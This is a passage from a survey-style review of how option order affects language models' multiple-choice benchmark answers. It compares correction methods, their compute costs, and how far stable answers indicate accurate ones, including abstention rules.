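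Even when the probabilities are available, they may not match the answer the model writes. *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compared the two on MMLU for four models trained to follow instructions. The prompt asked for a single letter, yet the most probable letter disagreed with the written answer on 10% of questions for Mistral-7B, 35% for Llama-2-13B-chat, 51% for Llama-2-7B-chat and 57% for Gemma-7B. For models that began with a space or the word "Answer", the researchers read a later token.

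For the two models whose letter probabilities and written answers disagreed on more than half of the questions, the written answers had a lower RStd than the letter probabilities did after PriDe. Gemma-7B scored 50.8% by its written answers and 30.2% by its uncorrected first-token probabilities. Correcting the probabilities in such cases improves a measurement that doesn't represent what the model answers in writing. For Mistral-7B, whose probabilities and written answers mostly agreed, PriDe lowered RStd further and improved accuracy.

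Letter preference is also harder to remove when a model reasons step by step. By the time the model has written "so the answer is", the preceding text has usually determined the letter, which may have a probability of 0.999. Dividing odds of 999 to 1 by a prior of 7 to 3 leaves about 428 to 1, so the answer stays the same. Any influence of the option order has already affected the reasoning, and correcting the final letter can't undo that. A researcher could estimate how probable each final answer is by generating many complete replies to the same prompt, but the model would have to go through the full reasoning for every reply.

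## What each correction gains for its cost

A researcher can reduce order effects by sending extra prompts for every question, or by training or altering the model once. The methods remove different effects, so the one that takes the fewest resources for one purpose may be useless for another.

### Correction and aggregation on the same questions

Ok and colleagues compared two prior corrections, PriDe and the variant of batch calibration, with one aggregation method, the reversal product, which combines an ordering with its reverse. They tested their open-weight models on benchmarks with at least three options and measured the results on the 95% of questions not used to estimate the letter prior.

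In the table, "calls" means the number of prompts per question that each method would need on a four-option test. A pair of models changes rank if one model scores higher in some rotations and the other scores higher in others. The last two columns give changes in percentage points, averaged over models and benchmarks. A question is stable-wrong if the model chooses the same wrong content in every ordering tested.

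| Method | Calls per question | Placement range, in points | Pairs changing rank | Accuracy | Stable-wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 16.7 | 15.4% | | |
| PriDe | 1.15 | 9.6 | 15.4% | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| Batch calibration variant | 1.15 | 8.2 | 15.4% | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Reversal product | 2 | 8.2 | 10.6% | +2.8 | +6.2 |
| PriDe, then reversal product | 2.10 | 5.3 | 10.6% | +2.9 | +6.6 |
| Batch variant, then reversal product | 2.10 | 4.6 | 10.5% | +2.9 | +6.8 |

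The combined methods need four calls for each sampled question and two for each of the rest, an average of 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 2 = 2.10 calls per question. With ten options, the average would be 2.40.

Prior correction needs far fewer extra calls than the reversal product to narrow the placement range. PriDe cut the range by 7.1 points with 0.15 extra calls, while the reversal product cut it by 8.5 points with one extra call. Both methods lowered balanced RStd from 6.4 to 3.6 points. On these two statistics alone, there is little reason to make the second call.

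By using a second call, the reversal product stopped 15.9% of the questions from flipping and made only 0.9% start flipping. Aggregation therefore mainly changes whether answers flip, while prior correction mainly changes which letters the model picks when they do.

Prior correction did nothing for rankings, probably because the effects of a letter preference largely cancel in a rotation's total score, so removing the preference hardly steadies that score. Scores still differ between rotations because individual questions switch between right and wrong, and only the reversal product made these switches less common.

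Applying PriDe before the reversal product narrowed the placement range by another 3.0 points (95% interval 1.8 to 4.4) and added a tenth of a call. It did not further reduce changes in rank.

Ok and colleagues also checked, for some of the models they had run in all 24 orderings, whether answers that were stable over the rotations stayed the same on other balanced sets of four orderings. Without correction, 14.6% of the stable questions flipped on another set, compared with 15.8% with PriDe and 4.6% with the reversal product. The reversal product's greater stability therefore extended beyond the rotations used to measure it.

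### Flips that settle on a wrong answer

The reversal product raised accuracy by 2.8 points, but it also raised the share of stable-wrong questions by 6.2 points. It resolved flips on 15.9% of questions. Of these, 38.8% settled on a wrong option, and they account for the whole increase. The proportion was almost the same for PriDe, at 38.1%, so the reversal product leaves more stable-wrong questions than PriDe because it resolves more flips.

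The other three in five, nearly 10% of all questions, settled on the correct answer. Accuracy rose by much less than that because the model had already answered many of these correctly in some rotations. A question that goes from correct in three of four rotations to correct in all four adds only a quarter of a question to the average score, and one that goes from correct in one rotation to correct in none subtracts the same amount.

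In nine out of ten newly stable-wrong questions, the model settled on the option it had already chosen most often across the rotations and their reversals. In about two in five, it had chosen a wrong option in every rotation, though not always the same one, so aggregation lost no correct answers. In the rest, it had answered correctly in at least one rotation, which the combined answer does not show.

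### The same methods on other measures

Guda and colleagues compared four methods on the three small models and four question sets they used to test caching. Consistency fine-tuning is their own method. The table gives the average change relative to the untreated model, and lower is better for the first three measures.

| Method | RStd | CKLD | Permutation bias metric | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
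| PriDe | −24% | +43% | +188% | +42% |
| Reversal product | −5% | +68% | −36% | +8% |
| Bias Node Pruning | 0% | +65% | −12% | +6% |
| Consistency fine-tuning | −8% | +93% | −59% | +20% |

PriDe did best on RStd and accuracy but worst on the permutation bias metric. CKLD rose with every method.

The results behind these averages differ widely between models. For Qwen2.5-3B, PriDe raised RStd on all four sets of questions. The average fell largely because of Llama-3.2-3B, whose RStd dropped from 31.8 to 1.7 points on MedMCQA and from 20.2 to 5.5 on QASC, a set of school science questions with eight options. Some of the figures are also doubtful, because the paper gives two conflicting sets of results for the third model, Phi-2.

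The size of the increase in the permutation bias metric is hard to believe. Guda and colleagues report 0.163 for Qwen2.5-3B on ARC-Challenge after PriDe. With four options, the metric cannot exceed 0.1875, and it reaches that value only if the model puts all its probability on one option in each ordering and picks each answer equally often across the orderings. Such a model would score 25%, but Qwen scored 80% with little variation between orderings. One possible explanation is that the corrected probabilities no longer added up to 1 when Guda and colleagues calculated the metric. Ok and colleagues' finding that PriDe leaves the flip rate roughly unchanged is safer evidence of the method's limits.

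### Training the model to give the same answer

Training can make a model less sensitive to order, after which each question needs only one call. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* does this with reinforcement learning. In GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a model writes several responses to one prompt, a program gives each a reward, and training makes the responses with above-average rewards more likely. The permutation-aware version, PA-GRPO, shows each training question with its options in five orders (four rotations and the reverse order) and has the model write eight responses to each order. It then compares all 40 responses, whereas ordinary GRPO compares only the eight that share an order.

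A response earns +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. It earns another +1 if it chose the content most common among the 40 responses, and −1 otherwise. Length and format also count for a little, so the possible totals are about +2, 0 and −2. If most of the 40 responses choose the same wrong content, each of those gets −1 + 1 = 0, and a correct response gets +1 − 1 = 0. These two rewards then don't favor the correct answer over the popular wrong one.

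The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B over all 24 orderings. Consistency is the average share of orderings in which the model gave its most frequent answer. TinyMMLU is a sample of about 100 questions from MMLU, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions written by experts.

| Version | ARC-Challenge: accuracy / consistency | TinyMMLU: accuracy / consistency | GPQA: accuracy / consistency |
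|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, direct answer | 73.0% / 82.5% | 54.2% / 68.9% | 27.3% / 40.0% |
| Untrained, step by step | 84.6% / 84.2% | 62.4% / 74.3% | 24.5% / 53.9% |
| Ordinary GRPO | 89.0% / 92.1% | 67.3% / 77.9% | 29.5% / 55.6% |
| PA-GRPO, direct answer | 86.5% / 89.9% | 66.5% / 77.9% | 31.0% / 54.1% |
| PA-GRPO, step by step | 89.3% / 92.9% | 67.9% / 81.9% | 32.1% / 57.2% |

The paper's main comparison makes training look more effective than it was, because it sets the untrained model's direct answers against the trained model's step-by-step answers. On ARC-Challenge, this gives a gain of 16.3 points, but the gain is 4.7 points when both versions get step-by-step prompts. Ordinary GRPO, which used the same reorderings but did not compare responses across them, also achieved most of that smaller gain. Comparing responses across reorderings added 0.3 points of accuracy and 0.8 points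 of consistency on ARC-Challenge, and 4 points of consistency on TinyMMLU.

One direct call to the trained model scored 86.5% on ARC-Challenge, compared with 78.9% for a vote over 24 direct answers from the untrained model. But the training used questions with known answers, so the model may have become better at answering such questions as well as less sensitive to order. It also remained sensitive to order on hard material, giving its most frequent answer in only 57% of the orderings on GPQA.

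The same experiments also tested PriDe, and the results resemble those of Ok and colleagues. On ARC-Challenge, PriDe raised Llama's accuracy from 73.0% to 79.1% but its consistency only from 82.5% to 83.0%.

Guda and colleagues propose a consistency fine-tuning method that doesn't require data labelled with correct answers. It uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the model's original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. The training minimises both a version of the permutation bias metric and the penalty for spreading probability evenly. On average, it cut the fluctuation rate by 52%.

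With this correction, Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy rose from 48.9% to 95.1% on QASC but fell from 45.4% to 38.3% on TeleQnA, a set of telecommunications questions, and from 37.0% to 32.1% on MedMCQA. On MedMCQA its permutation bias metric fell to 0.0000, yet reversing the options still changed 21% of its answers. Both can be true only if the leading options had almost equal probabilities on many questions, which the penalty for even probabilities apparently did not prevent.

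Guda and colleagues write that the training generally carries over to other tests, but in their detailed results, Llama's accuracy was lower in all 12 cases where it was trained on one dataset and tested on another. After training on TeleQnA, Llama scored 13.7% on QASC, where guessing would score 12.5%. Phi-2 did much better, rising from 15.8% to 92.7% on QASC after training on ARC-Challenge. Anyone using this method would have to recheck accuracy on each new kind of question.

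### Removing the parts that carry the preference

Choi and colleagues look for the cause of the preference inside the model. In their method, Bias Node Pruning, they find a direction in the last layer's values that represents the bias, then delete the weights that interact with it most in the step that produces token probabilities. They report higher accuracy and less bias for three models.

In Guda and colleagues' comparison, pruning changed Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy by less than one point on every set of questions. Llama-3.2-3B improved on all four sets, by 1.5 to 2.2 points on three and by 25 points on QASC. The deleted weights are also missing when the model does other tasks, so a developer would need to test it on more than multiple-choice questions. LoRA avoids this problem because a developer can detach the weights it adds.

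For models whose weights are unavailable, Choi and colleagues suggest adding an option to every question. This needs no additional calls, but later tests with irrelevant options showed that an added option can affect the choice between the original ones.

### Making the order invisible

Another approach removes the information about order before the model can use it. McIlroy-Young, Olson and colleagues (2024) introduced Set-Based Prompting in *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning*. The method gives every option the same starting position, so if the question ends at position 20, every option starts at position 21. A mask also stops the words of one option from drawing on those of another, though the text after the options can still draw on all of them. Swapping two options then leaves all position numbers and permitted connections the same, and McIlroy-Young and colleagues prove that the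 output cannot change.

The method needs no training and only one call, but it gives the model an input unlike anything in its training data. McIlroy-Young and colleagues report that the effect on accuracy is usually within the range that ordinary reordering produces. In *Order Independence With Finetuning*, Brown and McIlroy (2025) acknowledge that the unfamiliar format can lower accuracy, and they fine-tune models to read it. They report significantly higher accuracy on MMLU and on two benchmarks they kept out of the training, CommonsenseQA and ARC-Challenge.

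In *Set-LLM*, Egressy and Stühmer (2025) change the model in a similar way and always train it afterwards. They also let words in the question draw on later words, including the options. The options carry no letters or numbers, since these would reintroduce an order. The table gives results for two versions of Google's Gemma 2B trained on the same data. SIQA has three-option questions about social situations.

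| Version | PIQA | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA | SIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, average over orderings | 84.0% | 56.3% | 77.9% | 74.3% |
| Ordinary model, right in every ordering | 77.3% | 26.9% | 68.5% | 64.0% |
| Ordinary model, vote over the orderings | 84.2% | 60.2% | 78.7% | 75.4% |
| Set-LLM, one call | 85.8% | 65.0% | 80.2% | 76.2% |

One call to Set-LLM was more accurate than the vote in 16 of the 20 combinations of five base models and these four tests. Its success depended partly on an extra round of training on about 10,000 general instructions. Without that training, Set-LLM scored 57.8% on ARC-Challenge, slightly below the vote.

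The guarantee holds for exact arithmetic, but rounding errors can break it. Egressy and Stühmer therefore evaluated their models at 32-bit precision, which takes more compute per call than the 16-bit precision they used for training.

A model with such a guarantee can still be inaccurate. One of their intermediate versions ignored the order of all the words in the prompt, including those within the question, so reordering the options could never change its answers. It scored 32.1% on ARC-Challenge.

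### Questions without a list of options

A test can also avoid order effects by showing the model one option at a time. Hanna and Feng had their four models rate each option this way, from 0 to 100. This takes one call per option, as many as a vote over the rotations, and it did not consistently improve accuracy.

Tied ratings were a large part of the problem. Three of the models gave nearly all their ratings in multiples of five, so several options often received the same score. On MMLU, the tie-break alone determined whether the answer was right on 12.7% of the questions for GPT-4.1 mini, 18.8% for Qwen2.5-7B and 21.2% for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 4.9% for Claude Haiku 4.5, which used finer ratings. Ties don't explain about two-thirds of Qwen's and Llama's errors, in which the model rated a wrong option above the correct one.

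On the 78 MMLU questions with an option such as "all of the above", rating each option separately was 12 to 23 points less accurate than ordinary prompting.

The two-stage method, in which the model answers before it sees the options, takes two calls. For GPT-4.1 mini on MMLU, it lowered the flip rate by 7.6 points with no clear change in accuracy. For Qwen, it lowered accuracy by 5.8 points and did not reduce the flip rate. When a program matched the answer to an option by comparing texts, the flip rate was zero by construction, but accuracy fell sharply for every model.

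Separate scoring does have an advantage over order-blind models such as Set-LLM, whose choice between two options can still depend on which other options are listed. *Prism-1* (2026) describes a model that scores each option without the text of the others affecting the result. One of its experiments added an irrelevant option from a different question to each question. This moved 2–5% of the answers from one original option to another with ordinary lists and with Set-LLM, but it could not change Prism-1's scores for the original options.

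### When a one-time cost pays off

Suppose training costs as much as T calls, and the alternative is a method that takes k calls per question. The trained model needs one call per question, so it saves k − 1 calls each time, and training pays for itself after

N = T / (k − 1)

questions. Guda and colleagues measured 143 seconds for consistency fine-tuning on ARC-Challenge and 0.042 seconds per question afterwards, so their training cost about as much as 3,400 calls. Egressy and Stühmer trained each model for one to four hours per test. The table assumes 0.042 seconds per call for both, which is only a rough guide for Set-LLM because the hardware and models differ.

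| One-time cost | Against 2 calls | Against 4 calls | Against 24 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency fine-tuning, 143 seconds | 3,400 questions | 1,140 | 150 |
| Set-LLM, 1 hour | 86,000 | 29,000 | 3,700 |
| Set-LLM, 4 hours | 343,000 | 114,000 | 15,000 |

Compared with a four-rotation vote, the fine-tuning would save as much compute as it used within one run of ARC-Challenge, which has 1,172 test questions. Set-LLM would need at least two full runs of MMLU to break even in the same way. If 32-bit precision doubled the compute for each call, Set-LLM would save the equivalent of two calls per question over the vote instead of three, so it would need 50% more questions to break even. It would then never break even against the reversal product, which uses only two calls per question.

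The number of calls is an imperfect measure of running time, because a computer can run two prompts at the same time. In Guda and colleagues' timings, the reversal product took 0.049 seconds per question on ARC-Challenge, only 0.007 more than the fine-tuned model. At that difference, fine-tuning would make up for its training time after about 20,000 questions, instead of the 3,400 estimated by counting calls.

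The paper's dollar estimates are less favourable to training. It puts fine-tuning at $6–9 per run and voting with a cache at $1–2 per dataset, so training would pay off after three to nine datasets at the earliest. At the paper's price of $3.06 an hour, 143 seconds of computing would cost 12 cents, while $6–9 would cover two or three hours. The paper does not explain the difference.

PA-GRPO takes far more compute. Two passes over the training data require 80 written responses per training question, or 80,000 responses for 1,000 questions. If replies are of similar length, the trained model must answer about 27,000 questions to save as much compute over a four-rotation vote as those responses used, not counting the compute for updating the model.

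These sums assume that one trained model answers all the questions. Someone comparing 40 models would have to train each of them, and would then have scores for 40 altered models instead of the ones people use.

### Choosing a method for a purpose

A single run is often enough for one overall score on a long test, because letter preferences largely cancel when the correct answers are spread evenly over the letters. If the answers are spread unevenly, PriDe can reduce the effect of these preferences with little extra computation. The reversal product would probably raise the score, but it has the model answer every question twice, so the result should not be compared with other models' single-call scores.

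The second call helps more with rankings. The reversal product reduced the share of model pairs that changed places between rotations to about 10.6%, from 15.4% with prior correction. Every model in a ranking should go through the same procedure. Since some pairs will still change places, it would be better to report close models as tied on a leaderboard.

A single answer with serious consequences justifies many more calls, including all 24 orderings of a four-option question. Both the winning answer and the split between the answers are useful here. About two in five resolved flips settle on a wrong option, so a person should review any question on which the orderings disagree. A hospital or company that runs its own model on a steady stream of such questions could consider Set-LLM, but it would lose the warning that disagreement provides, because the model's answer can't change with the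 order.

When a service doesn't return probabilities, a vote is more practical than PriDe or the reversal product. In Hanna and Feng's tests on MMLU and ARC-Challenge, a vote over the rotations with a reasoning prompt was the most accurate method in seven of the eight combinations of model and test. If the budget allows only one call per question, asking for reasoning is usually the better choice. It raised accuracy in seven of the eight combinations, though some of the gains were small enough to be chance.

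## Whether stable answers are reliable answers

In everyday speech, a reliable answer is one that is likely to be right, but test-retest reliability requires only that a result repeats. Validity, a separate property, is whether a test measures what its designers intend. A person who believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia will choose Sydney however the options are ordered, so the answer is consistent but wrong.

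### Consistency and validity

Test theorists treat each score as the sum of a true score and a random error. A test's reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from the true scores, and the test's correlation with any outside measure cannot exceed the square root of this share. A test with a reliability of 0.64 can therefore have a correlation of at most 0.8 with, say, later job performance. A test with a perfect reliability of 1 may still have no correlation with job performance, so a consistent test isn't necessarily a valid one.

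Reordering the options reveals only biases tied to their position. A model that always chooses the longest option will give the same answer in every order, so its flip rate is zero whether or not it knows the subject. Reordering also can't reveal a preference for popular names, because that preference depends on the options' content.

Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues, in *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge*, warn that medical exams may reward such test-taking habits and overestimate a model's clinical understanding. To separate the habits from knowledge, they used language models to generate textbooks and exam questions about an imaginary organ, the Glianorex. No model could have memorised facts about this organ, so a high score without the textbooks would have to come from clues in the questions or from general reasoning. Reordering the options would not expose a reliance on those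 clues, because they move with the text.

### Accurate models flip less often

Models that change their answers less tend to be more accurate. Across 41 models and 12 benchmarks, Ok and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.95 between flip rate and accuracy. A value of −1 would mean that the order from lowest to highest flip rate exactly matched the order from highest to lowest accuracy. The correlation between positional skew and accuracy was only −0.33.

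Part of the link is arithmetic. A question flips only if the model chooses at least two different contents, and no more than one of them can be right. Every flipping question therefore has at least one wrong answer among its K answers. Over N questions, a model with average accuracy A gives N × K × (1 − A) wrong answers, so the number of flipping questions can't be higher than that. Dividing by N gives a cap on the flip rate:

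Flip rate ≤ K(1 − A)

With four options and 95% accuracy, the cap on the flip rate is 4 × 0.05, or 20%. At 99% accuracy, it is 4%. A very accurate model therefore has a low flip rate even if option order affects every question it sometimes gets wrong. At 75% accuracy, the cap reaches 100% and no longer limits the flip rate. With two options this happens at 50% accuracy, and with ten at 90%.

To see how much of the correlation the cap explains, Ok and colleagues divided each flip rate by its cap and shuffled the resulting ratios among the models and benchmarks with the same number of options. Shuffling preserves the effect of the cap but removes any other link between flip rate and accuracy.

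| Tests | Actual correlation | Typical correlation after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Two options | −0.74 | −0.76 |
| Four options, accuracy above 75% | −0.94 | −0.95 |
| Four options, accuracy 75% or below | −0.88 | 0.00 |
| Ten options | −0.98 | 0.00 |

Where accuracy on four-option tests was 75% or lower, the cap had no effect, yet the correlation was still −0.88, so the cap can't be the whole explanation. Above 75%, the cap could produce the entire correlation. Flip rate as a share of the cap had almost no correlation with accuracy there (0.04).

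The leading models had passed 85% on MMLU by early 2024, well into the range where the cap applies. A lower flip rate still goes with higher accuracy in that range, but this may follow from the arithmetic alone. This correlation is little help in telling which of two equally accurate models has steadier knowledge.

Another concern is that the flip rate and accuracy are calculated from the same answers. Ok and colleagues therefore measured the flip rate on four-fifths of the questions and accuracy on the remaining fifth, and found a correlation of −0.94. The correlation between the flip rate on one benchmark and average accuracy on five others was −0.89. A researcher could thus rank a varied group of models fairly well using questions without an answer key. However, these checks don't remove the influence of the cap, because a model that is accurate on one set of questions is usually accurate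 on another.

Guessing could explain why the link also holds where the cap has no effect. Suppose a model answers a share k of four-option questions correctly in every order and guesses at random on the rest. Its accuracy is k + (1 − k)/4. Four independent guesses have a 1/64 chance of all choosing the same content, so the flip rate over four rotations is 63/64 × (1 − k). If k is 40%, the model scores 55% and flips on 59% of the questions. If k is 60%, it scores 70% and flips on 39%.

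False beliefs break this pattern. A model that knows 70% of the answers and firmly believes something false about the other 30% also scores 70%, but it never flips. Rearranging the cap shows what a flip rate can prove about accuracy:

A ≤ 1 − flip rate / K

If a model has a flip rate of 40% on a four-option test, its average accuracy cannot be above 90%. But if its flip rate is zero, its accuracy could be anything from 0% to 100%, because each answer could be right or wrong.

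### Equal consistency, unequal accuracy

SCORE, the set of robustness tests by Nalbandyan and colleagues, reports a consistency rate, which is the share of a question's answer pairs that match, averaged over the test. Ten placements of the correct answer give 45 pairs of answers. If a model gives one answer nine times and a different one once, 36 of the pairs match, so the question scores 80%. The flip rate would just count this question as a flip.

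On MMLU-Pro, Llama-3 70B and Llama-3.1 70B both had a consistency rate of 76% when the options were reordered, but Llama-3.1's average accuracy was 9.6 points higher. When the wording of the prompt was changed, Llama-3 was slightly more consistent, at 72.0% against 70.8%, but Llama-3.1 was 6.6 points more accurate.

One such pair can occur even when there is a strong correlation across dozens of models. But the correlation comes from models of very different abilities, and people choosing a model usually compare a few similar ones. For that choice, consistency is a poor substitute for measuring accuracy on questions with known answers.

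Nalbandyan and colleagues suggest that, of two models with similar accuracy, the one that repeats the same mistakes is arguably preferable. This makes sense for a developer, who can find a repeatable mistake in testing and correct it. Someone who needs one answer may be better off with the model whose mistakes change with the option order, because a different answer after reordering the options is a warning that the first may be wrong. Combining the answers from several orderings can remove that warning by making a wrong answer stable.

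### Other changes to the prompt

A model that passes a reordering test may still change its answers when something else changes. SCORE includes two other tests that can show this. In one, the researchers asked every question with ten differently worded prompts, some with instructions to reason step by step. In the other, they ran the same prompt five times at a temperature of 0.7.

Mistral Large had the narrowest placement range of the nine models on MMLU-Pro, at 4 points, but its accuracy varied by 9.9 points over the reordering, rewording and sampling tests together. Llama-3.1 70B had a wider placement range, 6.2 points, yet its range over all three tests was only 6.3. A buyer who looked only at the reordering test would have picked Mistral Large as the steadier of the two, although Llama-3.1 70B varied less over the three tests combined. The combined range leaves out one prompt that sharply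 lowered every model's accuracy by requiring a single-letter reply.

Qwen-2 7B may answer consistently in repeated runs but not when the options are reordered. Nalbandyan and colleagues report a consistency rate of 92.5% for it on MMLU-Pro in the sampling test, while its accuracy varied by almost 14 points between answer placements. The 92.5% is doubtful, though, because the same passage names Llama-3.1 405B as the most consistent model on this test, with only 83.3%.

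The different kinds of stability can be expected to overlap somewhat, because hard questions make answers less steady under many kinds of change. In SCORE's sampling test on MATH, a set of competition problems with written answers, 85% of the answers to the easiest problems were identical in all five runs, compared with 29.6% for the hardest. Two models that differ greatly in ability will therefore probably differ in the same direction on several stability tests. The results for Mistral Large and Llama-3.1 70B suggest that this can't be assumed for models closer in ability.

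Medical researchers have also begun to report consistency across altered questions separately from accuracy. Ok and colleagues cite several works that present this consistency as a measure of reliability, including *ReMedQA*, a 2026 benchmark by Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues. Such measures can test more than option order, so a model with a low flip rate under reordering may still do badly on them.

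### Declining to answer when orderings disagree

Stability can also be a sign of confidence in a single answer. If a model gives different answers when the options are reordered, the user can reject them all. This rule is useful because models rarely abstain on their own. In the MedQAbstain benchmark, Cocchieri et al. (2026) removed the correct answer from medical questions and added the option "I abstain". Leading models rarely chose it, even when the question was hidden. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) reports that offering such an option makes models abstain more safely, but that even very accurate models often fail to abstain when uncertain.

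Trusting an answer because it stays the same across option orders assumes that separate lines of reasoning are more likely to agree on the right answer than to make the same mistake. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* describes this assumption for repeated sampling. The assumption fails when a model has a false belief, because every ordering then leads to the same wrong answer.

The strictest rule is to accept an answer only if the model gives it in every ordering. The scores that Pezeshkpour and Hruschka published in 2023 for their three-option logic puzzles can be used to estimate this rule's effect. GPT-4 was right in every ordering on 84.2% of the puzzles, right in only some orderings on 13.1%, and never right on 2.7%. The rule would have declined all of the 13.1% and any of the 2.7% on which GPT-4 moved between two wrong answers. The table gives ranges because the size of this last group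 can't be calculated from the scores.

| | GPT-4 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the original order | 92.3% | 64.0% |
| Puzzles declined | 13.1–15.8% | 74.1–75.4% |
| Accuracy on the remaining puzzles | at least 96.9% | at least 95.0% |
| Right answers lost, as a share of all puzzles | 8.1% | 39.4% |
| Wrong answers avoided, as a share of all puzzles | 5.0–7.7% | 34.7–36.0% |

The rule would have raised both models' accuracy on the puzzles they still answered, but each model would have lost more right answers than it avoided wrong ones. The rule would still have been far better than declining at random, in which case GPT-4 would have lost about 12 right answers for each wrong one avoided. InstructGPT would have become about as accurate as GPT-4 on the puzzles it still answered, but it would have declined three-quarters of all the puzzles. Whether that is worthwhile depends on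 how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

A newer method, from *Second Guess* (Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026), uses only two prompts. It asks a four-option question once as usual and once with "I don't know" inserted at a random place in the list. If the model's answer changes, the method gives no answer. This is partly a reordering test, because the new option pushes at least one original option to a later letter unless it lands at the end.

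The experiment tested four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on 100 questions from each of four benchmarks, without step-by-step reasoning. The averages imply that the method declined about 29% of all questions, avoiding a wrong answer on 20% and losing a right one on 9%. Wrong answers fell from 40% to 20% of all questions. Average accuracy rose from 59.8% to 68.4% among the questions still answered.

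The models seldom chose "I don't know". On MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-4B switched from a wrong answer to "I don't know" on only 2 questions, but to another of the original options on 21. Most of the benefit therefore came from answers being unstable, which a reordering test also detects.

A single prompt can provide a similar signal when the model's probabilities are available. *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (2024) reports that, in 15 chat models, the probability of the chosen answer was a poor estimate of how likely it was to be right. But in the models that did well on the test, wrong answers still tended to have lower probabilities than right ones.

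Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal compared their method with a rule based on entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible answers. Under this rule, a question went unanswered when the entropy was more than one standard deviation above average. The table gives shares of all questions, calculated from their averages.

| Method | Calls | Declined | Wrong answers avoided | Right answers lost | Wrong avoided per right lost |
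|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 1 | 12.8% | 8.3% | 4.6% | 1.8 |
| Second Guess | 2 | 29.4% | 20.1% | 9.3% | 2.2 |

Second Guess avoided more than twice as many errors as the entropy rule, but mainly because it declined more than twice as many questions. A fairer comparison would lower the entropy threshold until both methods declined the same number. The second call was more clearly useful after the researchers fine-tuned two of the models on the benchmarks. Second Guess then reduced the combined share of wrong answers and right answers lost by declining by 8 points, while the entropy rule reduced it by 2.5 points at most. Fine-tuning had made the models more confident in general, so entropy was less useful for identifying wrong answers.

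The gain also depends on how many errors the model makes. Second Guess cut the combined share by more than 25 points for Llama-3.1-8B on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions on which the model scored about 32%. It brought no improvement for Qwen3-4B on CommonsenseQA, where accuracy was about 85%.

For a model with 95% accuracy on four-option questions, the cap allows very different outcomes. If each error occurs in just one of a question's four rotations, declining to answer whenever the rotations disagree removes every error but leaves 20% of the questions unanswered. If all the errors are stable across rotations, the rule removes none of them.

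A model's probabilities for the options may help catch some of these stable errors. In Ok and colleagues' data, when a question whose answer flipped was compared with a stable correct one, the flipping question had the smaller gap between its top two options 88% of the time. When it was compared with a stable wrong one, this fell to 70%. This suggests that models are often less confident in stable wrong answers than in stable right ones. Someone using a model could therefore reject its answer if the orderings disagree or if the gap is small, though adding the gap test would also reject more right answers.

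For some commercial models, repeating the prompt may also work as well as reordering the options. With two of the OpenAI models, reordering changed about as many answers as sending the same prompt again.

A medical dataset, *A novel method for analyzing output variations from large language model* (2026), comes with code that compares seven rules for deciding when a model should decline a question. They include requiring the same answer under every rotation of the options, averaging the model's confidence across rotations, and measuring how much its probabilities vary. The dataset's own method fits a statistical model to the probabilities from different orderings to estimate how likely an answer is to be inconsistent, without needing the correct answers. In tests with Llama-2, Llama-3 and GLM-4, it did better at declining medical questions than the existing methods in the comparison.

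The code scores each rule in two ways. Retained accuracy is the accuracy on the questions a rule doesn't decline, so a rule can score well by answering only a few easy ones. Abstention F1 guards against this by combining the share of declined questions that the model would have got wrong with the share of all the model's wrong answers that the rule declined. These shares are 68% and 50% for Second Guess, which give an F1 of 0.58, and 64% and 20% for the entropy rule, which give 0.31. The entropy rule's score is low almost entirely because it declines too few questions, so neither measure is enough without the share of questions declined.

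### Asking without a list of options

Some researchers argue that knowledge is better measured without answer options. In answer matching, a model answers in its own words, and a grader, usually another language model, compares the reply with a reference answer. According to Hanna and Feng's summary, Chandak and colleagues (2025) found that answer matching agreed better with human judgements than multiple choice did.

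Removing the answer options might make stability a better sign of reliability. Without a list, a model can't favour a letter or a position, get a quarter of the answers right by guessing, or find the answer by ruling out implausible options. It also can't give stable answers through a habit such as choosing the longest option. Stable answers can still be false, since a model that has wrongly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia will write "Sydney" every time.

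Hiding the options also changes the question. Many exam questions have no single answer without the list, such as which of several statements is true or which of the listed treatments is best. Hanna and Feng measured the effect of hiding the options by running their two-stage method with and without the list in view while the model wrote its short answer. On MMLU, hiding the list lowered accuracy by 2.6 points for GPT-4.1 mini, 3.7 for Llama-3.1-8B and 4.7 for Qwen2.5-7B.

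Supporters of free-form answers could attribute these points to clues in the options, while defenders of multiple choice could say that the options made the question clear. The experiment can't separate the two explanations. A fair test would use only questions that people can answer without seeing the options.

Free-form scores also depend on the grader. When Qwen2.5-7B wrote its answer with the options in view, accuracy was about 1 point lower than with ordinary prompting if a language model matched the answer to an option, and 15 points lower if the text-matching program did. The flip rate was about the same as with ordinary prompting in both cases, so measuring it would not have revealed the problem with text matching. A language model is the better grader here, but its mistakes affect the score, so someone has to check a sample of its decisions by hand.

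Written answers are not necessarily more consistent than multiple-choice answers. All nine models in SCORE had their lowest consistency rates on MATH, where they had to write the answer instead of choosing a letter. When the wording of the prompt changed, no model's consistency rate on MATH exceeded 69.8%. Nalbandyan and colleagues attribute this partly to the format, since a written answer can vary in more ways than a letter. The MATH problems may also be harder than the multiple-choice questions. Asking the same questions in both formats, with several wordings of each, would show how much of the difference comes from the format.
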